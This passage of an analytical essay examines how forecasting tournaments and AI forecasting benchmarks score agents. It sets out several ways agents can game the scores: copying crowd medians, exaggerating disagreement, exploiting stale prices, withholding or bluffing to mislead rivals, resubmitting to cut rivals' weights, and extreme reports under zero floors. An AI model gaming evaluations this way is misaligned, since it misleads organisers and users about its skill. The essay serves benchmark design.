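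Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that a cognitive bias affecting early-resolving questions would produce the same pattern in these data. People may overestimate how often wars, resignations and breakthroughs happen within a few months. Hoga and Lehmann respond that forecasts tended to be too low on the 197 questions that could resolve early only as No, as impatience would cause. They think it implausible that a cognitive bias would reverse direction on those questions.

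That test doesn't rule out a tendency to expect too much change. Most of the 197 questions were about competitions, such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup. Such a tendency would raise forecasts about wars and resignations, but it wouldn't obviously raise or lower forecasts about a World Cup winner. The pattern was also less clear than in the main comparison.

The size of the gap also raises doubts about impatience as the cause. If the fixed-date forecasts in the table represent honest beliefs, the formula shows how much a forecaster would have to prefer early points. Moving from 32.9% to 36.4% requires valuing them at least 17% more, and moving from 70.4% to 79.1% requires at least 59% more. Both are strong preferences given that half of the forecasts looked ahead less than about four months, and a single level of impatience doesn't fit both. Impatience should also affect first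 forecasts more than last ones, because they have longer to run. The measured effect was slightly larger for first forecasts, but the difference was smaller than the margin of error. The data provide strong evidence of a bias on early-resolving questions, but only moderate evidence that impatience causes it.

### Four remedies for impatience

Hoga and Lehmann consider four remedies and find drawbacks in each.

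- **Pay more for later results.** Raising rewards at the same rate as the forecaster discounts them would restore honesty. The organiser would have to know that rate, which differs between people, and the payments would become hard to follow.
- **Score on a fixed date.** The organiser can ask whether China will have invaded Taiwan by January 1, and give no reward before then even if the answer is known sooner. If the date is too distant, forecasters may stop caring. Asking about several dates helps but gives only a coarse picture of when the event is likely. Forecasters may also win praise for an early success before any official score arrives.
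- **Offer no reward.** This removes the incentive to exaggerate along with the incentive to be accurate, and reputation would still matter.
- **Correct the forecasts afterwards.** The organiser would have to know exactly how much each forecaster had exaggerated.

They usually prefer the fixed date because it is simple. It works alongside score truncation, since truncation sets how much each day counts and the fixed date sets when the forecaster receives the result.

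### Can an AI agent be impatient?

Hoga and Lehmann studied people, so applying their result to AI agents is an inference. A language model has no obvious reason to prefer an earlier score, but its operator may. A company that needs a good position on this month's leaderboard to attract customers gains from a high forecast if the event happens this month, and may lose nothing this month if it doesn't. If the company tunes its agent to climb that leaderboard, the agent could learn to report high probabilities on questions that can resolve early, even without any preference about time.

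Training could have the same effect more directly, because reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards. If a developer trains an agent in a simulation that runs day by day and gives the reward when each question resolves, the discount acts as r in the formula. This is easier to fix than in a human tournament, because the discount is a software setting that the developer can remove. The developer can also raise later rewards to cancel it. A developer who trains on events that have already resolved, as with AlphaBet, can compute every reward immediately, so there is no delay to discount.

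Resolved events carry a different risk, because the developer has to choose which ones to include. Suppose a developer collects 100 old questions like the two-period example, all past their deadlines, and 100 newer ones that are halfway through. The old set contains 40 Yes and 60 No answers. In the newer set, 20 questions have resolved, all as Yes, and the developer drops the other 80. The training data then contain 60 Yes answers out of 120, so a well-trained model would learn to forecast 50% when a question opens, although the true chance is 40%.

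This kind of selection has already affected tests of AI forecasters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) examined a dataset of questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One was "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" Anyone who knows that this question resolved by early 2024 can infer that the answer is Yes without forecasting. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way. In another set, limited to questions that had resolved by August 2024, at least 10% were trivial for the same reason.

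A developer can prevent this by keeping a question only if its deadline has passed, regardless of when it resolved. The developer could check for any remaining bias by repeating Hoga and Lehmann's comparison on a model's forecasts, to see whether events the model gives a 30% chance happen less often when they can resolve early than when they have a fixed date.

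## Scoring against the crowd or the market at the same moment

A late forecast scores well largely because everyone knows more by then. An organiser can remove most of that advantage by subtracting from the agent's score the score of a benchmark taken at the same moment, usually the crowd forecast or a market price. News already reflected in the benchmark improves both scores, so it cancels out.

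*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends scoring AI forecasters against the crowd or market at the same moment because they can look up what people think. An agent that finds the crowd forecast for a ForecastBench question and repeats it will match the human standard without forecasting anything. If only the margin over the crowd counts, repeating the crowd forecast scores zero, so the organiser can even show that forecast to every agent.

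### Why honest reporting still pays best

Let b be the benchmark probability at the moment an agent reports r, and let S be a proper score, with higher scores better. An agent that believes q expects to beat the benchmark by

[q S(r, 1) + (1 − q) S(r, 0)] − [q S(b, 1) + (1 − q) S(b, 0)].

The second bracket doesn't contain r, so as long as the agent's report can't change b, the report that maximises the first bracket also maximises the difference. Under a proper score, that report is q.

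For the Brier score, the expected penalty is (r − q)² + q(1 − q) for the agent and (b − q)² + q(1 − q) for the benchmark. The agent's expected margin is therefore

(b − q)² − (r − q)².

The term q(1 − q), which shrinks as evidence arrives and so rewards waiting, cancels out. In the earlier comparison, the cautious agent B outranked the accurate agent A because B answered on the last day and A answered halfway. Against a benchmark that always matches the evidence, A's expected margin is 0 at both dates, while B's is −0.04 halfway and −0.036 on the last day. A therefore ranks first regardless of when each agent answers.

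The proof fails if the agent can move the benchmark. In its 2022 tournament example, Metaculus calculated the median from everyone's forecasts, including the forecaster's own. Suppose there are only two forecasters, the other one says 40%, and the agent believes 80%. The median of two forecasts is their midpoint, so the agent's report moves the benchmark, and its best report under the log score is about 69%. This effect is small in a large crowd, and the current definition in the Metaculus FAQ removes it by using the median of all the other forecasts.

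An agent can still influence the benchmark later if others see its forecast and follow it. Suppose the crowd says 50% and the agent believes 80%. Honestly reporting 80% gives an expected Brier margin over the crowd of 0.09 a day, but the margin falls to 0.01 if the crowd then moves to 70%. Reporting 65% would give a margin of 0.0675 a day as long as the crowd didn't react. The discussion under a forum post that Sempere co-wrote raises the related problem that a forecaster who is right to disagree with the crowd has a strong reason not to post the evidence.

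### Relative, peer and Alpha scores

Three scores in use or on offer apply the same idea with different benchmarks.

| Score | Calculation | Result of copying the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Relative score (Metaculus, older tournaments) | Agent's log score minus the log score of the median of the other forecasts | 0 |
| Peer score (Metaculus, current) | Agent's log score minus the average log score of the other forecasters, times 100 | Usually above 0 |
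| Alpha Score (Foresight Arena) | Brier score of the Polymarket price minus the agent's Brier score | 0 |

Foresight Arena averages the Alpha Score over the markets in a round. For each market's price, it uses the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers at the deadline for submitting sealed forecasts.

Metaculus began replacing the relative score in late 2023. According to Metaculus, the crowd forecast is so hard to beat that most forecasters had negative relative scores, which many found demoralising. Any change to how forecasts were combined would also have changed everyone's scores. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so a typical forecaster can do reasonably well.

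The peer score rewards copiers, however. Suppose two other forecasters say 40% and 80%, and an agent submits their median, 60%. Its peer score is +5.9 if the answer is Yes and +14.4 if it is No. The agent gains either way, as it would by submitting the average forecast under the relative Brier scores discussed earlier. The median isn't always the average, but the crowd forecast still usually has a positive peer score because, as Metaculus explains, it is less noisy than most of the forecasts that go into it.

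### What near-certain forecasts earn

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov illustrate the Alpha Score with a market at 60% and an agent at 80%. If the answer is Yes, the market's Brier score is 0.16 and the agent's is 0.04, so the agent earns +0.12. An agent that arrives late, when the market is at 98%, and reports 99% would earn +0.0003 (0.0004 − 0.0001) if the answer is Yes and lose 0.0197 if it is No.

If the agent's probabilities are right, the expected gain is 0.04 for the early forecast and 0.0001 for the late one. Matching one early forecast would take 400 late ones, and if the market is already at 99%, late forecasts would gain nothing however many there were, so flooding no longer works as a way to raise a total score. The log score gives more credit for small corrections near certainty. Under it, the same two forecasts have expected gains of 0.092 and 0.003, so about 29 late forecasts would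 match an early one.

Organisers can further reduce the value of a late entry by multiplying the margin by how long it lasts. The basketball analysis site Cleaning the Glass does this in its prediction contest. According to its *Predict Scoring FAQ*, the site compares each user's latest forecast with the crowd median for every hour a question is open and awards 10 points per day for each full point of Brier margin. A margin of 0.12 earns 120 points if held for 100 days and 0.05 points if held only for the final hour.

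Small corrections near certainty can still matter outside the contest. Sempere gives the example of whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail before October 2020. The difference between 3% and almost 0% matters a great deal to anyone living downstream. Some experiments on the forecasting site Foretold multiplied the margin on important questions so that small corrections would be worth making. Using multipliers is safe if the organiser sets them beforehand.

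### Waiting for a benchmark to fall behind

An honest agent reports r = q, so its expected Brier margin is (b − q)², the squared gap between the benchmark b and the best probability anyone could give at that moment, q. An agent that can choose when to forecast therefore does best by forecasting when that gap is widest. Waiting for the answer to become clear no longer helps in itself, but the agent still gains by waiting until it can forecast more accurately than the benchmark.

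Suppose the crowd says 50%, news raises the proper forecast to 90%, and the crowd takes a day to catch up. An agent that submits its one forecast during that day has an expected margin of 0.16 over the crowd, compared with zero if it submits just before the news or a day after it. Averaging scores over time reduces this advantage, because on a question open for 60 days, one day at 0.16 adds less than 0.003 to the final score. If each agent makes only one forecast and chooses when to submit it, the agent can gain the full 0.16.

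Crowd forecasts fall behind because people submit a forecast and forget it. If ten other forecasters all said 50% before the same news and four have since moved to 90%, the median is still 50% because the other six forecasts are out of date. Once six have moved, the median jumps to 90% and an agent can gain nothing on the relative score. The peer score compares the agent with each person separately, so the gain shrinks gradually as people update. An honest 90% has an expected peer score of about +22 when six forecasts are out of date and +15 when four are.

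When Metaculus considered ranking people on the last forecast they made before the crowd forecast appeared, it listed as one advantage that the ranking would not reward finding stale questions. The spot peer score in its bot tournaments works in a similar way.

### Market prices that lag behind the news

Prices can also go stale. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) calls a price stale if it has not changed despite public information that should plausibly have moved it. The paper lists stale prices and thin order books, where few people are offering to trade, among the reasons even good market prices are not fully efficient.

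Angelini and De Angelis (2026), in *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, measured the lag in Kalshi prices minute by minute across 1,438 professional basketball games. They built a separate estimate of each team's chance of winning from the pre-game price, the score and the time left. When that estimate moved by 10 percentage points in a minute, the price moved by only about 6.4. Five minutes later, the price had closed nearly half of the remaining gap, after allowing for further events in the game. Prices lagged more when trading was thin, and they lagged even after obvious events such as a change of lead.

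Traders could not profit from the lag because the difference between buying and selling prices was larger than the predictable movement. A forecaster who is only scored doesn't pay that difference, so an agent can gain points from a lag that traders have no reason to correct. Trading costs can also keep two markets' prices for the same event apart, and an agent scored against the staler price could gain points by copying the other.

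These gaps are often too small to matter much. If the price starts out right and then moves 6.4 points when it should move 10, the remaining 3.6 points give an agent an expected margin of only 0.0013. An agent needs a gap of about 14 points to gain 0.02. Angelini and De Angelis also did not find that their estimate was better than the price in general, since both had a Brier score of 0.164 over the games as a whole. An agent using such a model would gain little unless it forecast just after big plays.

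Some pricing errors last much longer, such as the bias towards 50% that Le measured in political markets. If Le's slope of 1.83 for Kalshi multiplies the log odds, a price of 70% corresponds to a probability of about 82%, and an agent that corrected for this would have an expected margin of nearly 0.016. The agent would not need news or any knowledge of politics. It would only need to favour the subjects and lead times where prices are furthest off. An organiser can apply the same correction to the benchmark, although Le warns that the pattern varies by platform and trade size.

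### When the benchmark is fresher than the forecast

Foresight Arena's benchmark has the opposite problem. Agents can submit forecasts at any time before the deadline, but the contract always compares them with the price at the deadline, so an agent that submits early competes against a price that reflects later news.

In the basketball data, Kalshi prices had an average Brier score of 0.204 a day before the game and 0.199 just before it began. An agent that submitted the market price a day early would have scored about 0.0046 worse per forecast than the closing price, even though it matched the market exactly when it answered. In the earlier worked example, an honest forecast made halfway through would score 0.08 worse than an honest price on the last day. The Alpha Score compares forecasts made at the same moment only for agents that wait until the deadline, as Foresight Arena's reference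 agent does.

The organiser could instead record the market price when each agent commits its forecast. Agents would no longer be at a disadvantage for answering early, but they could all look for moments when the price was stale. With one shared deadline, they at least all face the same price.

A known deadline also gives people time to influence that price. If a market is accurately priced at 70%, a trader who pushes it to 60% just before the deadline raises the expected score of every agent that has already committed to 70% by 0.01. An operator who wanted to advertise an agent that beats the market might pay to do this. Foresight Arena chooses markets with high trading volume, which makes the price more expensive to move, and there is no record of anyone trying it.

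### Useful corrections and artefacts

A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the software for Good Judgment Open, defended relative scoring in the discussion of Sempere's post, arguing that people should look for questions where the crowd is wrong because correcting those improves the combined forecast. This is a good argument on a public platform, where an agent that notices an abandoned question and submits an up-to-date forecast helps anyone who reads the page. Submitting sooner helps readers more and, under a time-averaged score, earns the agent more points.

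The argument depends on the correction reaching someone. Foresight Arena keeps forecasts sealed until after the deadline, so an agent that spots a stale price gives nobody else better information while the price is still stale. Its score may still be evidence of skill if the agent recognised the importance of a court ruling before traders did, but if it only received the ruling a minute earlier, the score measures the speed of its news feed.

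In other cases, the benchmark was never a real forecast. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) compared 15 language models with prices on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. To be fair to models that could not search the web, one comparison used the market price at each model's training cutoff, the date when its knowledge ends. If nobody had traded by then, the benchmark was the opening probability, which is 50% by default. A forecaster can beat 50% with only a rough idea of how often such events happen. The models were still substantially less accurate than the market overall, but an agent that could choose its questions would benefit from choosing the ones with no trades. Similarly, if the best offer to buy is at 20% and the best offer to sell is at 80%, the midpoint price is 50% even if no trader believes that is the probability.

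Organisers can leave out markets with little trading or a wide gap between buy and sell offers. They should base that decision only on information available when the agent made its forecast. If they drop a market because its price later turned out to be wrong, the outcome affects which forecasts count, and honest reporting may no longer earn the best expected score.

Relative scoring also undervalues agreement. An independent forecast that matches the crowd earns nothing, even though it makes the crowd forecast less sensitive to later mistakes. According to the same discussion, some people may hear "disagree when you are right" as "disagree", and someone who thinks a good crowd is badly wrong is usually mistaken.

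### The bot that would have won the Trade Signal Tournament

From April 2021, Metaculus ran tournaments in which everyone could see the crowd median at all times. Metaculus later calculated that a simple bot that copied this median on every question would have finished first in the Trade Signal Tournament and won around 15% of the prize money. If the bot's owner had shared it with ten friends, their bots would almost certainly have won most of the prize money without adding any information.

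The subtraction gives a copying bot a relative score of exactly zero, as intended. But most people scored below zero, so a score of zero ranked high. The prize formula also gave a score of zero a positive share in proportion to coverage, and a bot can easily get full coverage by holding a forecast for the whole window.

In November 2021, Metaculus introduced the hidden period to stop bots from copying the crowd median. A bot that only copies cannot forecast until the median appears. In the platform's worked example, with a $1,000 pool and the median hidden for half the window, such a bot still won $68, about half of what it would have won with the median always visible. It won nothing when only the hidden period counted towards coverage.

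A slightly better bot would submit 50% while the median was hidden and copy the median afterwards. It would get full coverage but would be less accurate while the median was hidden. If the hidden median is 80%, and that is the right probability, the bot's expected score is 0.19 lower during that period, or about 0.05 lower on the whole question if the period is a quarter of the window. Metaculus estimated, using data from the Trade Signal Tournament and one other, that hiding the median for 20% to 30% of each question's duration would have put this bot below the 50th percentile, with very little prize money.

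Metaculus called the analysis preliminary, and it probably overstates how well a hidden period works against today's agents, because its hypothetical bot knew nothing about the questions. During the hidden period, a language model can make its own rough forecast or copy the price of a similar question on Polymarket, then switch to the crowd median when it appears.

A longer hidden period would make copying less profitable, but readers would have to wait longer to see the crowd's median forecast. Metaculus acknowledged that it could hide the median permanently if its only aim were to reward accuracy, but it also wants to publish good forecasts. By default, Metaculus hides the median for two or three days on most questions, although some tournaments have hidden it for weeks.

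Depending on the benchmark, copying the market price can earn no credit or a perfect score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested an AI system on unresolved markets by scoring its forecasts against the current price instead of the outcome, and reported a Brier score of 0.0522. The reasoning was that prices are informative, so a skilled forecaster should rarely be far from them. This is a quick check on whether a system's forecasts are sensible, but an agent could get a perfect score by copying the price.

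### How many forecasts it takes to show an edge

Subtracting a good benchmark's score leaves small differences, which luck can easily hide. With the market at 60% and the agent at 80%, as before, the agent scores +0.12 if the answer is Yes and −0.28 if it is No. If 80% is the correct probability, the agent gains 0.04 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16 on a single question.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive the general formula. When the event has probability q, the variance of the Alpha Score on one market is

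4q(1 − q)(b − r)².

A copier has a variance of zero as well as a score of zero, so its record contains no information about its skill. For any other agent, the number of forecasts needed to detect a true edge α is about

n = 6.2 × variance / α².

The 6.2 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the edge if it exists and a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume even odds and a typical gap of 15 percentage points between agent and market. Under these assumptions, detecting an edge of 0.02 takes 348 forecasts, or 50 rounds of seven markets, and detecting an edge of 0.01 takes 1,392 forecasts, or 199 rounds.

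Those figures assume a 15-point gap whatever the edge, which describes an agent that disagrees strongly with the market and is often wrong to do so. An agent whose probabilities are accurate has an edge equal to the squared gap. For that agent, an edge of 0.01 means a gap of 10 points, and the same formula gives about 620 forecasts. However, the calculation treats every market as independent. Ten markets about one election provide much less evidence than ten about unrelated events, so a real contest may need more forecasts than these figures suggest.

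Foresight Arena's published leaderboard comes from a simulation, so it does not measure how any AI model performs. Its invented agents are labeled with the names of real models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The paper's introduction attributes the results to the deployed system, but the results section states that a random-number simulation produced them. The best simulated agent finished 0.0049 ahead of the market after about 350 forecasts, with a standard error of 0.0036, which is too uncertain to count as an edge. In their May 2026 revision, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov still promised live results for a later version, and none appear to have been published since.

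The paper suggests scoring only the markets where an agent meaningfully disagrees with the price, to get clearer results from fewer forecasts. An agent could raise its total under that rule by exaggerating its disagreement. Suppose the minimum disagreement is 10 points, the price is 60%, and the agent believes 67%. An honest report earns nothing because it isn't scored. A report of 70% is scored, and its expected margin is 0.07² − 0.03², or 0.004.

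## Paying for improvements on the previous forecast

An organiser can also score each forecast against the one submitted just before it and pay the difference between their scores. Copying then earns nothing, and an agent that waits may lose the payment to a rival who makes the same improvement first. But each forecast becomes the benchmark for the next one, so an agent that reports more than once can influence the forecast it is later paid to correct.

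### The market scoring rule

Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, calls this arrangement a market scoring rule. A sponsor posts an opening forecast. Anyone may replace the current forecast at any time by agreeing to pay off the person who made it. If S is a proper score, with higher scores better, an agent that moves the forecast from p′ to p receives

S(p, x) − S(p′, x).

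With the Brier score, where lower is better, the payment is the old forecast's score minus the new one's. Suppose the sponsor opens at 50%, and three agents then move the forecast to 70%, 60% and 90%.

| Move | Payment if Yes | Payment if No |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A: 50% to 70% | +0.16 | −0.24 |
| Agent B: 70% to 60% | −0.07 | +0.13 |
| Agent C: 60% to 90% | +0.15 | −0.45 |
| Total paid by the sponsor | +0.24 | −0.56 |

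The scores of the forecasts in the middle cancel out, so the total is the Brier score of the opening forecast minus that of the last one, however many agents report in between. If the answer is Yes, this is 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. A sponsor who opens at 50% can never lose more than 0.25. For the log score multiplied by a constant b, *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) gives the largest possible loss as b ln N when the sponsor starts by giving N possible outcomes equal probability. Because agents can owe money, Hanson requires each one to show that it can cover its largest possible loss, for example with a deposit.

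Forecasters gain nothing by flooding under this rule. Repeating the current forecast pays zero, and moving from 50% to 70% in ten small steps pays the same total as moving there in one.

### Reporting once and reporting twice

An agent that reports only once cannot change the forecast it replaces, so honest reporting pays best, as it does against any fixed benchmark.

This no longer holds for an agent that will report again. Suppose a merger needs approval from both the US and EU regulators, and each has a 50% chance of approving it, independently of the other. Alice knows the US decision and Bob knows the EU decision. The sponsor sets the opening forecast for the merger's approval at 25%. Alice can forecast first, then Bob, then Alice again, which researchers call the Alice-Bob-Alice order.

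If Alice is honest, she reports 50% after a US approval and 0% after a refusal. Bob can then work out the answer and report it. If Alice stays silent, Bob reports 50% or 0% based on the EU decision alone, and Alice can then work out the answer and report it herself.

| Alice's first move | Alice's expected payment | Bob's expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| Stays silent | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

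Alice doubles her payment by withholding what she knows. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) proves more generally that she earns the most by choosing the first report that minimizes Bob's payment. Her last report will be honest and will combine both agents' information, so the total paid to the two of them is fixed.

Alice can earn even more by misleading Bob. Suppose the US regulator has refused. Alice earns 0.0625 if she honestly reports 0%. If she instead reports 50%, as though the regulator had approved, she loses 0.1875. But if Bob believes her and knows that the EU has approved, he raises the forecast to 100%, and she earns 1 by moving it back to 0%. The EU approves half the time, so her expected payment from bluffing is 0.3125.

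Bob would soon stop believing an agent that always bluffed. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) notes that bluffing can last in equilibrium only if the bluffer randomises. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) cites earlier work on a restricted setting in which traders never mislead one another in equilibrium, even though the rules allow it. Withholding is the more robust problem, because Alice profits from it in the merger example even when Bob knows what she is doing.

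### Information that overlaps and information that combines

Alice gains by waiting because her information is worth more after Bob has reported. In other situations it is worth less. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and Alice and Bob each have a separate piece of evidence that points to the right answer 80% of the time. The expected payment is 0.09 for whoever reports first and about 0.042 for whoever reports second. The second payment is smaller because the second piece of evidence often just confirms the first, so Alice should report at once, before Bob does.

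Agents therefore report overlapping information sooner, because each loses if a rival reports first. They delay reporting information that has to be combined, because each would rather supply the last piece. In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner call the first kind substitutes and the second complements, and illustrate them with a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading is worth less to a commuter who has already seen the clouds. The dew point or the temperature alone is little help in predicting rain, but rain is likely when the two are close together.

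Chen and Waggoner prove that if traders' information consists of substitutes in a strong sense, then in every equilibrium traders reveal it essentially as soon as they can. If it consists of complements in the same strong sense, they delay as long as possible. Much real information falls between these extremes. Whenever the strong substitutes condition fails, immediate disclosure by everyone is not an equilibrium for at least one order of trading.

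Chen and colleagues had earlier shown that, under the log score, honest, immediate reporting is the only equilibrium when the traders' evidence is independent given the true answer. For example, customers might be forecasting whether a factory used good or poor materials, each knowing only whether their own product broke in its first month, which has a 1% chance with good materials and a 10% chance with poor ones. They also showed that honest reporting is not an equilibrium under this score when the traders' facts are independent of each other and jointly determine the answer, like votes in an election or the two merger decisions. In that case, if trading can go on without limit, no equilibrium reveals everything in a finite number of trades.

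Whether agents report promptly also depends on the score. Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu (2021), in *Timely Information from Prediction Markets*, consider an event with a 2% chance and agents whose separate signals are each right 80% of the time. Such agents would report at once under the log score, but under the Brier score the third report has the highest expected payment, so an agent that expects to be first will wait. One positive signal raises the probability only from 2% to about 7.5%, and it takes several to move the forecast far. Ban finds a similar difference for quantities such as company earnings, when analysts' signals follow a joint normal distribution. Honest and prompt reporting is best under the log score unless the signals are too strongly correlated, but under the Brier score it is never best for an analyst who will report again.

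Chen and Waggoner show that an organiser cannot always design a score that turns agents' information into substitutes. Agents that all read the same news probably hold mostly overlapping information and will tend to rush to submit. Agents with access to different private databases have more reason to wait for one another. The organiser usually doesn't know which kind of agents it has.

### Ban's discount and its price

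Ban proposes three rules that make honesty the best response to other honest agents. One pays every participant the score of the final forecast. Participants then gain nothing by misleading each other, but they also gain nothing by reporting early, and a bot that contributes nothing earns as much as the best forecaster. Another rule gives each agent only the lowest of the payments it has earned, so a second report can lower its payment but never raise it. Agents then report once, whenever it suits them, and keep any later news to themselves.

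Ban prefers discounting, which multiplies each forecast's score by a weight k that falls over time. An agent that replaces forecast p′ with p receives

k(t) S(p, x) − k(t′) S(p′, x),

where t′ is when the earlier forecast was made and t is when the new one is. The score must never be positive, so the Brier score enters with a minus sign.

Suppose the opening forecast and Alice's first forecast in the merger example each have a weight of 1. When Alice corrects Bob, she is paid his error multiplied by the weight of his forecast. If that weight is below ½, silence earns her less than 0.125 × ½, or 0.0625, the amount she earns by being honest. The bluff also earns less than that, so she does best by reporting the US decision immediately.

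The discount reduces the reward for late improvements, even when they respond to the most important news. If the forecast being replaced has a weight of ¼, moving it from 50% to the correct answer earns 0.0625 instead of 0.25. The organiser also has to choose how steep to make the discount. The minimum safe steepness depends on how the agents' information is related, which Ban concedes is typically known only in outline. A very steep discount would be safe in theory, but it would leave later forecasters with almost no reward.

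Discounting can also fail when the agents' signals are perfectly correlated. In Ban's example, each measurement of a quantity is off by the same unknown amount, either too high or too low with equal chance. Anyone who sees both a high and a low measurement can calculate the exact answer. An expert gets a measurement on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, and the expert gets another on Tuesday. If the expert reports on Sunday, the public has a 50% chance of knowing the answer on Monday, whereas staying silent gives the expert a 75% chance of being able to announce it on Tuesday. Under the log score, an exact answer can score so much higher than an approximate one that no discount is steep enough to make the expert report on Sunday.

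Finally, the rule pays agents for repeating the current forecast, because it gives the new score a lower weight than the previous one, so the same penalty counts for less. Ban considers the effect minor. Chen and colleagues had proposed a discount that avoids this problem by applying the same weight to both scores in each payment, but it reduces the opportunity for bluffing without eliminating it.

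The flaw could become serious with software forecasters if the organiser follows Ban's suggestion to lower the weight with each new forecast instead of with the clock. Ban suggests this because the discount would then be steepest just after major news, when many agents are updating and have the most to gain from deception. But suppose the forecast is correctly at 60% with a weight of 1, and each new forecast has half the weight of the last. A bot that resubmits 60% has an expected payment of 0.12 the first time, 0.06 the second and 0.03 the third. After five repeats the weight is 1/32, and a rival with real news can earn very little. If the weight depends on the clock, a bot can't lower it by resubmitting.

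### Races to report first

When agents hold the same information, the market scoring rule pays the one that reports it first. Infinite Games, the Bittensor forecasting network, described a version of the rule in its README as an alternative to the time-weighted score it was using. Its appeal was that miners who added nothing new would score zero. The developers also wanted to avoid a "latency game", in which miners compete to submit just before the others.

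Schoenebeck and colleagues give examples of such races in other markets. Courtsiders attend tennis matches and send out the score seconds before the broadcast, so that someone can trade on it. The US Open once ejected 20 of them. A company laid a $300 million cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for a trading signal from 14.5 to 13.1 milliseconds. The price would have moved moments later anyway, so hardly anyone else benefits.

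In their model, agents spend effort looking for an answer, and only the first to report it is paid. If the chance of finding it rises in proportion to the effort, the agents' combined costs use up the whole expected value of the answer. A forecasting contest could produce the same waste if operators paid for faster news feeds and constant polling to gain a few seconds.

For decisions with a single deadline, Schoenebeck and colleagues propose a market that gives every honest agent the same expected reward, which removes the benefit of being first. Each agent has to report how likely its evidence would be under each possible outcome, which is harder than stating a probability. An organiser could instead score all forecasts made in the same hour against the one standing when the hour began. Agents would then gain nothing by submitting earlier within the hour, but the sponsor would pay more.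 If ten agents all correctly move a forecast from 50% to 90%, the sponsor's expected cost is 1.6 instead of 0.16.

### Replacing negative payments with zero

Infinite Games could not easily charge its miners, so its proposal replaced negative results with zero when adding up a miner's scores. If an organiser applies such a floor to each payment, forecasters no longer maximise their expected payment by reporting honestly.

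Let the current forecast be p′ and the agent's belief q. Any report above p′ pays only if the answer is Yes, and pays more the higher it is. Any report below p′ pays only if the answer is No, and pays more the lower it is. With mistakes costing nothing, the best report is always an extreme one:

- reporting 100% has an expected payment of q(1 − p′)²;
- reporting 0% has an expected payment of (1 − q)p′².

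Suppose the forecast stands at 60% and the agent agrees with it. The agent earns nothing by honestly reporting 60%, but on average it earns 0.096 by reporting 100% and 0.144 by reporting 0%. It therefore does best by reporting 0%, even though it thinks the event will probably happen.

The floor also removes the limit on the sponsor's costs. Once the forecast is at 0%, the next agent can gain by moving it to 100%, and the one after that can gain by moving it back. Each pair of moves costs the sponsor exactly 1 whatever the outcome, because the agent who was right earns 1 and the other pays no penalty. Without the floor, a sponsor who opened at 50% could lose at most 0.25 on the whole question.

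A floor on a miner's total over many questions does less damage. A miner far above zero still loses by its mistakes, but one with a negative total can gamble on its remaining questions with nothing more to lose. Hanson's deposit avoids the problem because agents can lose what they put down. In a contest scored in points, the organiser could give every agent the same starting balance, large enough to cover its worst possible losses. Adding a fixed bonus to every forecast would also keep payments positive, but it would reward flooding.

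### Trading profit as a score

Some benchmarks have agents trade instead of scoring their forecasts with a formula. A contract on Kalshi or Polymarket pays $1 if an event happens, so an agent that thinks the price is too low can buy. As under the market scoring rule, agents gain by correcting a price before others do. But on an exchange, they also choose how much to stake, and they pay fees and the difference between buying and selling prices.

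*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Each model could search the web and place trades every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their starting capital.

| Model | Return by February 14 | Return by March 9 | Share of settled positions that made money |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −16.0% | 30.9% |
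| Grok 4.20 | −4.4% | −20.0% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −20.5% | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −25.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −30.5% | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −30.8% | 15.4% |

GLM-4.7 finished first, although fewer than a third of its settled positions made money. Grok 4.20 had the best record on settled positions and was up 15.5% on February 6. It lost 9% of its account in one session on February 11, when several related positions lost money at once. If the contest had ended on February 6, Grok 4.20 would have looked like a profitable forecaster.

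The share of winning positions doesn't reliably measure skill either, because a contract bought at 90 cents should win about 90% of the time if the price is right. Weather markets also made up 71% to 97% of settled positions, depending on the model, so the results are weak evidence about forecasting in general.

Two agents with identical forecasts get the same Brier score, but they can earn different profits if they buy at different times or stake different amounts. Suppose both correctly believe that an event has an 80% chance. One buys at 60 cents and expects to make 33% on its money. The other buys a day later at 75 cents and expects to make about 7%. If the first agent stakes $100, it expects to gain $33. If it stakes $1,500, the most the benchmark allowed in one market at the start, it expects to gain $500 but may lose the full $1,500.

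Agents can also sell before the outcome is known. GPT-5.2 held only 16.6% of its positions until they settled. Profit on an early sale depends on where other traders move the price, so an agent can profit by predicting the market rather than the event.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that an agent can show a profit without any forecasting edge by betting aggressively on near-certain events. They offer no trading records as evidence, but the arithmetic is plausible over a short contest. Suppose an agent buys 20 unrelated contracts at 99 cents, one after another, each with 15% of its account. If the prices are exactly right, its expected profit is zero before fees. It still has an 82% chance of winning all 20 and finishing about 3% ahead, a return that would have beaten every model on Kalshi. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a purchase at 99 cents is almost no evidence of skill, but their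 ranking by account value counts a dollar earned that way the same as any other.

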